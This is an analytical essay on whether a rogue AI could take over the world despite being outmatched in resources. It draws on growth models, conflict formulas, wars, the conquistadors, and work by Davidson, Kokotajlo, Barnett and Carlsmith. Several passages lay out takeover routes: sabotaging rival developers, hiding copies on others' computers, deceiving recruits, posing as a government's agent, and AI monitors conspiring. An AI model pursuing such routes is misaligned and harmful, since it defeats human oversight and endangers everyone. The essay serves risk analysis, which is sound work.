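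To stop this, a government would have to block many sales that its own companies wanted to make. Each sale makes both firms richer but shrinks the lead of the country as a whole. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. Davidson expected American AI systems to tell workers in German factories how to build new robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. He concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thought the most likely way for this to happen was for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

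He also mentioned a small group that seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AIs to run its government and much of its economy. Such a group could block any sales it wanted to. A misaligned AI that had taken over the same government could too, and it would have no voters or shareholders to compensate for the lost income.

A majority bloc might hesitate to leave the others behind because its own members could be next. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thought a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

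His second argument is about unclaimed resources, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. Davidson was unsure whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything. If a country with 60% of world output got 60% of the new resources, expanding into space would not increase its share. But space could make a temporary lead permanent. A leader on earth eventually runs out of new technology to discover and the others catch up, whereas one that has claimed most of the solar system may stay ahead without further inventions. This is the closest thing in Davidson's analysis to lasting control, and it requires somebody to have a large lead first.

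Davidson set aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. That makes the economics easier to follow, but force is the most obvious response a country might make as its share of world output fell towards 1%. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that the American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He replied, more speculatively, that a large enough economic lead would bring a technological lead, which might eventually let the leader disable its opponents' nuclear forces.

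### Could a company do it by trading?

In an appendix, Forethought considers a single company, which is closer to Hanson's original subject. The company would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's thinking power, but would still need factories, machines and robots.

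Davidson valued the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. He supposed, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would need between eight and nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else's capital grew. Davidson originally called the plan plausible but unlikely. He became somewhat less sceptical after deciding that he should have started his calculation from when the AI had finished improving its own software and would be far more capable.

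Kokotajlo was much less sceptical. In a long exchange below the analysis, he argued that a company could outgrow the world by trading with it. It would sell software, drugs, films and advice, and spend the income on raw materials and labour. It would use these to build robots and factories that could soon build more of themselves. Once this private economy was larger than everyone else's, the company would no longer need the world's money.

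Kokotajlo and Davidson first disagreed about whether rivals could keep up by copying the leader. Kokotajlo said that spies and engineers work at human speed, so if the leader was advancing a hundred times faster than normal, a product that took rivals six months to copy would be hopelessly out of date by the time they finished. Davidson replied that the rivals would also be using powerful AI, so copying would speed up along with invention. They turned out to be assuming different scenarios, since Kokotajlo thought nobody else would have comparable AI until it was too late. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead might be too much to overcome during a very fast software explosion. But he expected that explosion to reach its limits while the building of robots and factories still had years to go, which would give the others time to catch up.

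They also disagreed about suppliers. To move quickly, the company would need ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the most advanced chips, and Davidson thought they could demand a large part of the profits. If the company refused, ASML could wait six months and make a deal with the next AI developer. Kokotajlo suggested that the company could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such firms keep their secrets on machines with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. He thought going to the suppliers would delay the company by many months, because ASML's factories contain years' worth of the suppliers' output. He was most impressed by Kokotajlo's suggestion that the company might sabotage every other AI developer, which would leave ASML with nobody else to wait for.

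Governments can also tax the profits. A robot factory in Germany is part of the German economy no matter who designed the robots. Kokotajlo agreed that governments would collect a lot of money this way, but he doubted that it would help them much, since the company would keep its best AI for itself and would not sell anyone the means to compete with it. He compared the situation to the mines and railways that Europeans built in their colonies, which did not make the colonies equal partners.

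That comparison weakens the case for winning by trade alone, because the colonial powers had armies. A company that only trades needs courts to enforce its contracts and a government that leaves its factories alone. Kokotajlo himself assumed that nobody would attack the leader or impose a very strong embargo. An AI known to be rogue could hardly count on that, though one that still passed for a loyal company product might. At the end of the exchange, Davidson would still have bet against a company succeeding on economic grounds.

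### How large are the leads now?

Nobody has a monopoly on the best AI today. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026 with a record score of 174 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, five points above the previous best. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it, and Hong lists them together at the top. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind.

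At METR's doubling time, an AI with a six-month lead can do tasks about three times as long as its rivals can. That gives a business a real advantage, but one far short of the monopoly in Davidson's appendix.

If growth accelerates, a small lead can become a large one. With the equation above, a leader who starts 5% ahead is 1.5 times as large as the follower at time 0.9 and about 6 times as large at time 0.99. The follower's best hope is to copy the leader, which the equation leaves out.

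Comparisons of public models may also miss the most important leads, since the top companies have stronger models that they have not released. They also guard their methods. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators private evidence but removed from the published version most of what they had found most informative, saying this was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

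Secrecy of that kind may not stop a determined government. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. A year earlier, Kokotajlo told Davidson that leaks would stop once AIs replaced the people who know the secrets. Both could be true, because the theft would happen before AIs replaced those people. In that case, the two countries would begin the explosion with nearly the same AI, and the one with more chips and factories would have the advantage.

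## Does the side with more resources usually win?

An AI that never catches up with the rest of the world might still beat it if resources only loosely determine who wins. Under the inequality in the first section, *kA* > *fR*, even a slightly stronger side is certain to win. Economists who study conflict usually give each side a probability of winning instead.

### A formula for the odds

A contest success function turns what two sides put into a conflict into each side's chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known version for rent-seeking, in which firms and lobbyists compete for favours. As Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the same idea covers wars, strikes, lawsuits and election campaigns. The formula is

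*p* = *A*^*m* / (*A*^*m* + *B*^*m*)

where *p* is the AI's chance of winning, *A* is what it commits to the fight, and *B* is what its opponents commit (*fR* in the earlier notation). The exponent *m* measures how much size matters. As *m* falls towards zero, the contest approaches a coin toss. At *m* = 1, each side's chance equals its share of everything committed. As *m* grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win.

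The formula treats both sides as equally good at fighting, but Hirshleifer noted that one can multiply each side's resources by a coefficient for effectiveness. Replacing *A* with *kA* gives these chances for an AI outmatched 100 to 1:

| Skill multiplier *k* | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

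The AI must be 100 times as effective to have even odds, whatever the exponent *m* is, but *m* determines how much a smaller advantage helps. An AI that is ten times as effective has a real chance of winning if *m* is 0.5, but very little chance if *m* is 2.

Nobody knows the right value of the exponent *m* for a war against an AI. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show that economists can derive the ratio formula from several quite different starting points, which is a reason to take its shape seriously, but the shape doesn't determine *m*. The value of *m* greatly affects the AI's chances. Assuming equal skill, the AI with $100 billion from the second section, which faced military budgets 29 times its size, has about a 3% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and about 0.1% at *m* = 2. Repeated attempts widen the difference. If 100 AIs, each outmatched 100 to 1, made independent attempts, the chance that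 at least one would succeed is 63% at *m* = 1 and 1% at *m* = 2.

A side may also commit far less than it owns. Hirshleifer describes two equally capable sides fighting over a prize worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The side that values the prize more spends about 66 and ends up with 93% of it, while the other does best by spending nothing. If the world mistook a rogue AI for a minor nuisance, it might act like the side that values the prize less, but this would be unlikely once it understood what it could lose.

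That example uses a second formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*c*(*B* − *A*)))

where *c* is a constant. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited an open battlefield where everyone can see everything. He preferred the difference formula where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under it, even a side that commits nothing keeps some chance, or some share of the prize. With *c* = 0.04 and an opponent committing 100, that chance is 1.8%.

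An AI that has hidden copies of itself on other people's computers is in something like this position. But under the difference formula, the weaker side's chance of winning falls when both sides grow in proportion. If both grow tenfold and *c* stays the same, an AI outmatched 100 to 1 goes from a 1.9% chance to practically none, while under the ratio formula its chance doesn't change. *p* can also be read as a share of the prize, and a small share would not give the AI control of the world.

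### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a much less forgiving model during the First World War. Suppose each of the AI's units destroys enemy units at a rate *a*, and each of the defenders' units does so at a rate *b*. The two forces then shrink according to

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

Both *aA*² and *bB*² fall at the same rate, 2*abAB*, so the difference between them stays constant throughout the battle. The AI therefore has forces left after its enemies have lost all of theirs only if *aA*² was larger than *bB*² at the start.

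In Lanchester's model, an AI outnumbered 100 to 1 would need units 10,000 times as effective. It faces 100 times as many attackers, and they have only one-hundredth as many targets to fire at, so the 100-fold disadvantage applies twice. Hirshleifer treated this model as the extreme case of the ratio formula in which *m* is infinite, since the stronger side always wins.

The square comes from assuming that every unit can fire at any enemy unit all the time. Being 100 times as effective is enough to match a hundred enemies if soldiers fight one against one in a narrow pass, or if the enemies turn up one after another. Whether they would turn up that way depends partly on whether the defenders stick together.

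Lanchester's law is more useful as a warning about head-on battles than as a forecast. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, the military scholar Stephen Biddle complained that nobody had found empirical support for the law or for the old rule that an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender. The law also fits some kinds of attack very badly. For example, one flaw in widely used software can let an intruder disable thousands of machines, and having more of those machines doesn't protect against this.

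### The two world wars

Premise 2 fits the largest wars on record. In 1938 the great powers that would become the Allies had a combined output 2.4 times that of the future Axis powers, according to Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*. Their advantage fell to 2 to 1 in 1941, after Germany had conquered France, and rose to 3.3 to 1 by 1944. The Allies used this advantage to build 2.6 combat aircraft and 4.3 tanks and self-propelled guns for every one the Axis built, according to Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*. The richer side also won the First World War, in which the main Allies built 8,919 tanks and their opponents built 100.

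In the Second World War, the poorer side was winning until about the end of 1941. Germany and Japan had surprise, speed and better generals, and Harrison thinks their armies at times seemed close to complete success. He says this changed in 1942, when the fighting became a war of attrition and the Allies could replace their losses more easily.

Time is therefore part of the explanation. The aggressors in both world wars planned short campaigns that would end before their enemies' larger economies could affect the outcome. According to Harrison, this plan worked against Czechoslovakia in 1938 and France in 1940, but failed at the Marne in 1914 and outside Moscow in 1941. He also doubts that the Allies won through better morale or leadership. They had so much more equipment that they could recover from a disaster like Gallipoli, as the Axis could not after Stalingrad.

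The Axis powers also tried to change the ratio by capturing other people's resources. By 1942 they had taken over lands where nearly 350 million people had lived before the war. The territory the Allies then controlled had produced only 1.3 times as much in 1938 as the territory the Axis controlled. But Harrison found that incomes fell wherever the Axis conquered, and occupied France produced less each year. An AI that seized factories by force could have the same trouble, unless it could run them without the workers' cooperation.

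Two wars between overlapping groups of countries are a small sample, and the resource ratios were around 2 or 3 to 1, so we can't infer from them what happens at 1,000 to 1. The wars do suggest that a much poorer attacker should avoid a long war of production unless it can first become the richer side.

### How often do weaker sides win?

Wars between unequal opponents are more common than world wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) took a standard list of wars since 1800 that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers have other commitments, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

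A later book by Arreguín-Toft, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, extended the count to 200 conflicts up to 2003. Stronger sides won 71.5% of them. Their record got steadily worse:

| Period | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

Arreguín-Toft attributed the upsets to strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare or bombing civilians, attacks the enemy's will to fight. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite kinds, the weaker side won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 when they used the same kind. A longer war helps the weaker side because the public or the elite in the stronger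 country gets tired of a war it expected to win quickly.

A 28.5% success rate for weaker sides is less of a problem for premise 2 than it first appears, because the power ratios exaggerate the gap between the sides. Multiplying population by troops nearly squares a country's size, so a side with ten times as many people and ten times as many soldiers counts as 50 times as powerful after the halving. This roughly describes the United States and North Vietnam, whose ratio Arreguín-Toft put at 53 to 1 with allies included. A side at his minimum of 5 to 1 could have little more than three times as many people and three times as many soldiers.

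The definition of "win" matters even more. Arreguín-Toft assumed that the stronger side was the attacker, and he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for it. North Vietnam won by outlasting the Americans and taking over South Vietnam, but it never came close to governing the United States. A rogue AI attempting takeover would be a weak attacker, which is much rarer. The political scientist T. V. Paul found only twenty wars started by the weaker side between 394 BC and 1993, eleven of which are in Arreguín-Toft's data. The twenty include Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel, both of which had limited aims.

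Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide and people who will feed, inform and replace them. An AI lacks the mountains and villages that guerrillas rely on, but it might use data centres in a friendly country and get help from people it had deceived or paid. Its lack of territory helps in one way, because there is no capital city to capture. But anyone who finds an AI's hardware can switch it off, and chips are much harder to replace than rifles.

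These wars may be more relevant to what would follow a successful takeover, when the AI would be the occupier and people would be the guerrillas. The record since 1950 suggests that the AI could struggle to keep control. However, much of the guerrillas' success depended on the occupier's restraint and its public's impatience. When Russia could not beat the Chechens and their neighbours in the forests of the Caucasus, it cut down the forests, and the resistance collapsed in 1859. A rogue AI has no voters to lose patience and may have no scruples about using such methods.

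Two further results help explain why simple comparisons of resources mislead. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard ratio of military capabilities predicts the outcomes of armed disputes barely better than random guessing. They predicted outcomes far better by applying machine learning to the same data, so resources do help predict who will win, but the simple ratio leaves out most of that information. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, got better predictions for great powers by subtracting from a country's resources what it must spend on policing, protecting and serving its own people. That correction would favor an AI because it has no population to feed, although it must pay for its chips and electricity.

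### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo's examples are far more lopsided than anything in the world wars. In the June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued against the idea that an AI starting in a laboratory would need godlike intelligence or technology to overcome everyone else. He picked three commanders who took control of large regions with tiny forces, within about thirty years of one another.

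| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | Mexico, 1519–1521 | Peru, 1532–1533 | Indian Ocean, 1507–1515 |
| Own force | About 500 soldiers on landing | 168 men when he seized the emperor | About 1,200 men at Malacca |
| Opponent | Aztec Empire, several million people | Inca Empire, perhaps 10 million people | Rich port cities and their fleets |
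| Local help | Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs | Inca nobles and subject peoples | Timoji, an Indian privateer, at Goa |
| Technology | Steel, horses, a few guns | Steel, horses, a few guns | Ocean-going ships with heavy cannon |
| Held afterwards | Spain ruled until 1821 | Spain ruled until the 1820s | Hormuz until 1622, Malacca until 1641, Goa until 1961 |

Cortés relied on native allies, not just 500 Spaniards, to defeat the Aztec Empire. He first won over towns that resented paying it tribute, and then Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. He entered their capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner. In 1520 the governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had defied, sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him. Cortés defeated its commander and recruited most of the men. Soon afterwards the people of Tenochtitlan drove the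 Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, rebuilt his army, and captured Tenochtitlan in August 1521 after a long siege. By Kokotajlo's figure, native allies made up 98% of his army.

Pizarro arrived as a civil war between two Inca brothers was ending. He invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting in Cajamarca and seized him there while an Inca army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him, so Pizarro could use him to collect a huge ransom in gold and silver and to hold off an attack. Pizarro killed him in 1533 and ruled for a while through other members of the royal family. One of them, Manco, rebelled in 1536 and besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco.

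Afonso, by contrast, wanted ports and control of the shipping between them rather than an inland empire. He took Goa in 1510, lost it within months, and retook it later that year. In 1511 he defeated a much larger garrison to capture Malacca, which controlled the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. He failed to take Aden in 1513.

Kokotajlo and some of his readers disagreed about how much of this was due to technology. The Spaniards fought mostly with swords, and their guns took about two minutes to reload. Kokotajlo noted that many of them swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that their enemies nearly wiped them out several times. These readers thought he underrated horses, which foot soldiers in the Americas had never had to face, and ships that let the Portuguese leave the seasonal routes everyone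 else relied on. One quoted a military historian who thought military technology in the Americas was thousands of years behind the Old World's.

Kokotajlo thought technology was necessary, but he doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He also credited the invaders' cunning, which he thought came from experience. Spain had recently conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent most of a century building forts around Africa. The people they attacked had no experience of such visitors and often misjudged what they would dare to do. No AI will have practised taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggested that greater intelligence might give it a similar advantage.

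Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey. The newcomer can start small, since each victory brings allies for the next battle and defeated rivals may change sides. Looking only at the conquistadors' equipment, Kokotajlo would have guessed that they could beat forces ten times their size, but they brought down empires about 10,000 times their size. A participant in the discussion objected to treating their advantage as a multiplier and compared conquest to an epidemic. Kokotajlo agreed with the participant that once each victory adds more strength than it uses up, the size of the final conquest depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer.

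The epidemic comparison helps explain how 500 men could matter so much, but it doesn't imply that conquest continues forever. Someone in the same discussion observed that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation.

### What the critics said

#### Disease

Barnett thought Kokotajlo had missed the main cause. Drawing partly on the historian Alfred Crosby, he argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases killed enormous numbers of Native Americans and very few Spaniards. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro did and started the civil war by killing the emperor and his heir. Barnett cited estimates that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late 19th century.

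Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had no such help. He also argued that even if disease cut the empires' strength by 90%, the Spaniards were still outnumbered a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one. Barnett replied that strength does not fall in proportion to population. A society that loses nine people in ten also loses commanders, harvests and the ability to organise, and may hardly function as a state. In the first section's terms, Kokotajlo was counting the epidemic's effect on *R*, while Barnett was arguing that it also sharply reduced *f*, the fraction able to resist together.

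The order of events in Mexico partly supports each of them. Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and captured Moctezuma before smallpox reached the Aztecs. But he then lost the capital, and the epidemic struck it before he returned and took it for good. Kokotajlo pointed out that the disease killed Cortés's allies as well as the Aztecs. He at first added the caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

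The Battle of Plassey in India suggests that a small force can win without the help of an epidemic. In 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army of some 50,000 led by the ruler of Bengal. Clive had secretly arranged for Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, to hold back his troops. The company installed Mir Jafar as ruler, and eight years later it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

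#### Who actually did the conquering?

Calling a victory Spanish is odd if 98% of the winning army was Mesoamerican. The historian Matthew Restall made this point in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, where he described the search for native allies as a standard procedure of conquest throughout the Americas. When Pedro de Alvarado invaded the Guatemalan highlands in 1524, he brought thousands of allies from central Mexico and expected to find local enemies he could play off against each other. He found them in two Maya groups, the Cakchiquel and the Quiché. During Manco's siege of Cuzco, Pizarro's Andean allies grew from fewer than 1,000 to more than 4,000, and Restall thought the Spaniards would probably have died without them.

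These allies had their own goals. The Tlaxcalans wanted to destroy an old enemy and had reason to think they were using the Spaniards to do it. On this account, a coalition of local powers beat the Aztecs with decisive help from a few hundred foreigners who had useful weapons.

Kokotajlo could accept nearly all of this objection, because he had already described the conquests as diplomacy. It would be fatal only if he had claimed that 500 men overpowered millions. The question is why the Spaniards, the smaller partner, ended up in control. Within a few decades Tlaxcala was a subject of the Spanish crown, though treated better than its neighbours. Part of the explanation must be that the Spaniards had ships, a steady supply of newcomers and a distant state behind them. Kokotajlo stressed that neither Spain nor Portugal committed its full strength to these wars, but he conceded that claiming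 to represent a powerful king may have got Cortés and Pizarro a hearing. A rogue AI would have no such king, but it might borrow the authority of a government or large company by seeming to act for it.

#### Choosing the winners

Kokotajlo's examples could be cherry-picked, since anyone can find astonishing conquests by looking for them. He argued that three from one small corner of Europe in one generation are unlikely to be flukes. He had also picked Cortés and Pizarro first, predicted similar stories from the same period, and found Afonso after a short search.

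That is a fair test of whether other successes existed, but not of how many attempts failed. When asked, Kokotajlo estimated that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar. He thought most of them had found no empire to conquer. This is probably true of some, and it suggests how conquest worked. A few hundred men could take over a state that already had roads, storehouses and a habit of paying tribute, but they starved where there was no such state to take over.

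If a dozen expeditions failed for every two that succeeded, the success rate would be about 14%. An expedition would then be a poor investment, but the rate would still be far too high for anyone to rely on the resource ratio to prevent a takeover. The figure depends on Kokotajlo's guess, and nobody in the debate properly counted the expeditions.

#### Slow and partial control

Barnett objected that Afonso mostly took trading ports. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a state, with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had. Both are correct, but holding forts around the Indian Ocean gave Afonso far less control than ruling the lands behind them would have.

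Control was incomplete in the Americas too. The Spaniards at first did not speak the local languages, so they left native nobles in charge and collected tribute through the existing system. Restall noted that they never controlled all of Yucatán during the conquest period. A remnant of the Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Cortés took the top position in the Aztec empire in 1521, but Spain needed generations to turn that into direct rule.

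A ruler can depend on local officials and still keep control for a long time. Spain governed Mexico this way for three centuries, and so much silver flowed to Europe that prices there rose. Such a ruler can take most of what it wants and prevent any official from becoming a rival. But this control is looser than the complete domination in Bostrom's definition, and people under a similar AI ruler would have more opportunities to resist than they would under an AI that had replaced them at every task.

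### Owning resources and commanding them

In all these cases, the winners used other people's resources. Cortés got soldiers from Tlaxcala and from the expedition sent to arrest him, Pizarro got gold by controlling a man millions obeyed, and Clive got an enemy army to stand still.

The arithmetic for gaining allies is the same as for theft in the second section. Suppose the defenders have 1,000 times the attacker's resources. At *m* = 2 and with equal skill, the attacker has one chance in a million of winning. If it persuades the owners of 40% of those resources to fight on its side, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 600/401, or about 1.5, and its chance of winning rises to about 31%.

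Cortés's conquest is consistent with a modified form of Premise 2. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, he commanded a very large army against a starving city, so the side with more resources at the decisive moment did win. It doesn't follow that an attacker must *own* more than its opponents at the start. A defender of Hanson's argument can still argue that the attacker must come to *command* more, and that this is very hard.

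Recruiting allies may have been easier for Cortés in 1519 than it would be for an AI. The Tlaxcalans hated the Aztecs and had no idea what Spanish rule would bring, whereas people today have read about the conquistadors and spent years discussing what a rogue AI might do. Few would knowingly join one. But an AI might not tell people what they were joining, just as Cortés did not tell the Tlaxcalans.

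## Would everyone else, and their AIs, act on the same side?

Cortés could raise an army in Mexico because the peoples there were already fighting one another. Premise 5 of Hanson's argument is that, by contrast, everyone else would resist a rogue AI together and in time. Barnett offers a reason for optimism that requires less goodwill. If many AIs are similarly strong but have different goals, each has its own reasons to stop any other from taking over.

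### Barnett's case for rival AIs

Barnett points out that wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses all follow something like a Pareto distribution today, in which a few holders have a great deal and most have little. Even so, a single holder rarely has more than about 80% of the total. He therefore thinks it unlikely from the start that one AI could easily take over the world.

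A commenter on his outline suggested comparing the power of biological species as well, since one species dominates all the others. Individuals and businesses are also doubtful comparisons for conquest, because governments stop them from seizing one another's property. Nations are a closer comparison, since no higher authority protects them.

Barnett expected most opponents to reply that AIs would join forces against people. In one version of this reply, AIs will coordinate so well that they can merge into a single agent. He used "merger" to mean a bargain in which two agents with different goals become one agent that pursues a combination of both. Another commenter pointed out that engineers already merge models by combining their weights, but Barnett doubted that this reliably merges the models' goals.

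He expected skill at coordination to improve gradually. People would see power becoming more concentrated among AIs, notice the harm before it became extreme, and pull back if the downsides looked too great. He thought AIs would coordinate only modestly better than humans when people hand over control, and that we could leave any later problem to our smarter descendants.

But people often see a problem coming and still fail to fix it. One person who replied to Barnett gave the examples of climate change, ransomware and the early weeks of Covid-19, when the danger was visible but the United States effectively prevented most testing. They expected dangerous AI to develop over a few years and people to waste most of that time.

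Barnett also doubted that AIs would unite because they are copies of one another. Several companies train their own models, and developers then adjust each model for different uses, which adds more variation. Even exact copies might want different things. If each copy wants money for itself, the copies compete, because "itself" refers to a different individual in each case. Philosophers call such preferences indexical. Copies that all want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible share the same goal, so they don't have this conflict.

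Some theorists expect AIs to cooperate without communicating. An AI that knows another AI reasons exactly as it does can choose as if it were choosing for both. Barnett replied that this misunderstands why coordination is hard. Members of a large organisation have to synchronise their communication and work without too much waste, and a theory of rational choice doesn't solve that problem.

His arguments work well against a perfect and instant alliance but are weaker against an ordinary conspiracy. The officers who carry out a coup usually have different ambitions and don't fully trust one another, but they need to cooperate only until the government falls.

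### Four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates these possibilities in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. He distinguishes four types of "decisive strategic advantage", by which he means roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans.

| Type | What would be enough for a takeover | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from other AIs | Keeping the rest of the world stronger than any one AI |
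| Coordination | A group of AIs agree to try together | Stopping AIs from conspiring, or relying less on AIs for defence |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Making sure that they don't all have the motive at once |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a longer period, without any agreement | Catching and correcting each case before the next |

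The resource argument mainly addresses the unilateral type. Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly avoid this type, and should try to, by making sure no single AI could take over even if it wanted to. But he points out that the obvious way to do this, using other AIs to restrain each one, creates the conditions for another type. If people can restrain a powerful Agent A only by using Agents B, C and D, then all four together may be strong enough to defeat everyone else.

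In the notation of the first section, the guards are part of *R*. If they change sides, *R* shrinks and *A* grows. Once AIs command more than half of the resources available for fighting, they are stronger than everyone else if they unite, even if the first rebel had very little. The size of the world economy then doesn't protect people, because the conspirators already run much of it.

Even so, the guards might be unable to conspire if they can't communicate without people noticing. People could also rely on software that isn't an agent, on tools whose behaviour they can verify, or on defences that take far fewer resources than the attacks they stop. Carlsmith thinks such measures could be important for AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but he doubts that people could prevent highly superintelligent AIs from coordinating.

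The correlation types don't require a conspiracy. Carlsmith imagines Agent A escaping from a laboratory and copying itself onto server farms in one country. Agent B, which has never heard of A, later does the same in another country. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, they could lose control to AIs that are fighting one another. People may have time to deal with A before B escapes if the escapes are six months apart, but they may not if the gap is only a few days.

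Many AIs could also act at once because they see the same opportunity, such as a war or a natural disaster. Or one rebellion could set off others. An AI that was waiting for a better moment might join in to get a share of the spoils, or because it expected a crackdown to end its chance to rebel later.

Carlsmith notes that no human could take over the world today without other people's cooperation, but large groups probably could. He asks how much of our comfort about this comes from those people's good intentions and how much from other obstacles, such as the difficulty of organising them. Those other obstacles may be smaller for AIs.

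### How often do states unite against a threat?

Political scientists use the word "balancing" for what premise 5 requires, which is that weaker actors join forces against one that threatens to dominate them. Many have treated it as something close to a law. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the subject, wrote that hegemony leads to balance and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". (Hegemony here means that one state dominates most of the others.)

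Most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from other times and places, including Assyria and its neighbours, Rome's rise in the Mediterranean, ancient India, the Warring States of China, and the Americas before and after Columbus. The outcome "over and over again" was hegemony. States sometimes balanced against the rising power, but too little or too late.

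In a companion article the same year, William Wohlforth and eight co-authors argued that one good counterexample refutes a universal law and "eight such examples demolish it". That is correct, but eight chosen cases can't tell us how often balancing fails. The article also reported that, in a wider survey of world history, systems of several great powers frequently gave way to one dominant power. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that the stronger versions of the theory can't survive the evidence, though a weak version might. States may often try to balance but fail to prevent one power from dominating.

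The main difficulty is that every state gains from stopping a conqueror but would prefer that others do the fighting. Political scientists call this buck-passing. In 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany and left Britain and France to fight Germany. Germany defeated France the next year, and could then send most of its army east. States close to the threat have more reason to fight than distant ones, and strong states have more reason than weak ones because a weak state's help would make little difference. Weak states often submit, or join the conqueror in the hope of sharing the gains.

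States may not agree on who the threat is. Kaufman and colleagues note that several powers may want to dominate at the same time, so an alliance against one can help another succeed. A state may sensibly side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbor, and discover too late that it has helped the more dangerous of the two.

Would-be conquerors take advantage of all this. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Both were groups of independent states that fought frequent wars and formed alliances against strong neighbours. The state of Qin conquered all the others in China, but no state managed this in Europe.

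Hui argues that theorists have studied what stops conquerors much more closely than what helps them. A conqueror can offer each member of an alliance a separate deal, bribe officials and lie about its plans. It can also reform its government to raise more soldiers and taxes and keep control of what it conquers. Reforms such as hiring mercenaries, borrowing from financiers and selling public offices bring in resources quickly but don't build a state that can administer a large empire.

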